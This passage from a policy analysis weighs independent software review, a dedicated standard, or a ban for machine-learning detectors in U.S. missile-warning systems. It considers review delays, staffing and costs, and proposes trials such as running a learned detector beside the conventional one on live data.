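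The Air Force accepted SBIRS Block 20 48 days after its dedicated test ended. If a full NSCCA took six months and began only after that test, the wait would have been more than seven months. For a learned detector, the delay would recur with each retraining. If a contractor retrained the network every year and each check took six months, the version in service would always be between six and eighteen months old, and a new type of missile might appear in the meantime. The three partial requirements would save some of this time by dropping the coding rules and the fault rule, but they would keep the independent examination, which is likely to be the slowest part.

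Most of the delay from a separate standard would come from writing it. In civil nuclear power, the first large study of reactor risk came out in 1975, the benchmark for radioactive releases in 1986, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy statement on using risk-assessment methods in 1995. While the Pentagon wrote a warning standard, it would have to hold learned detectors back or field them under the existing rules. It may have some time to write one. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

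A ban on learned components would avoid delays for review, but it would also block any improvement that only those components could provide until the Pentagon lifted the ban. Engineers would also have to write rules by hand for each new missile or source of false reports.

Both kinds of review need staff. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, so the office is poorly placed to take on more work.

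### Evidence that would decide

A trial of NSCCA on one conventional warning release would show how long the check takes and how many serious errors it finds that the developer and operational testers missed. Finding several would greatly strengthen the case for extension, or at least for the three partial requirements. If a long search found none, the money might be better spent on improving operational testing. The Air Force's unpublished discrepancy reports from past checks of weapon software may already contain useful evidence.

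The Pentagon could test a numerical standard by asking two teams to draw event trees independently for the same warning system. Saltini and Pan's limit would be usable if the teams' estimates were close. If one team estimated one in a million and the other one in a billion, officials could not say whether the system met the limit. Strategic Command's error categories, such as false reports and missed events, could supply real frequencies for the early branches of the trees.

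Evidence for or against a ban on learned detectors would have to come from running one beside the conventional detector on live data, with no connection to the command posts, as the Air Force did with the Block 10 ground system. The trial would need to measure how often the two made the same mistake, as well as which made fewer mistakes. If the learned detector were no better, the Pentagon would have no reason to accept its hidden risks. If it removed most false reports and still caught every launch, a ban would give up a measurable benefit, though the trial would not show how the detector would behave in an attack unlike anything in its data.
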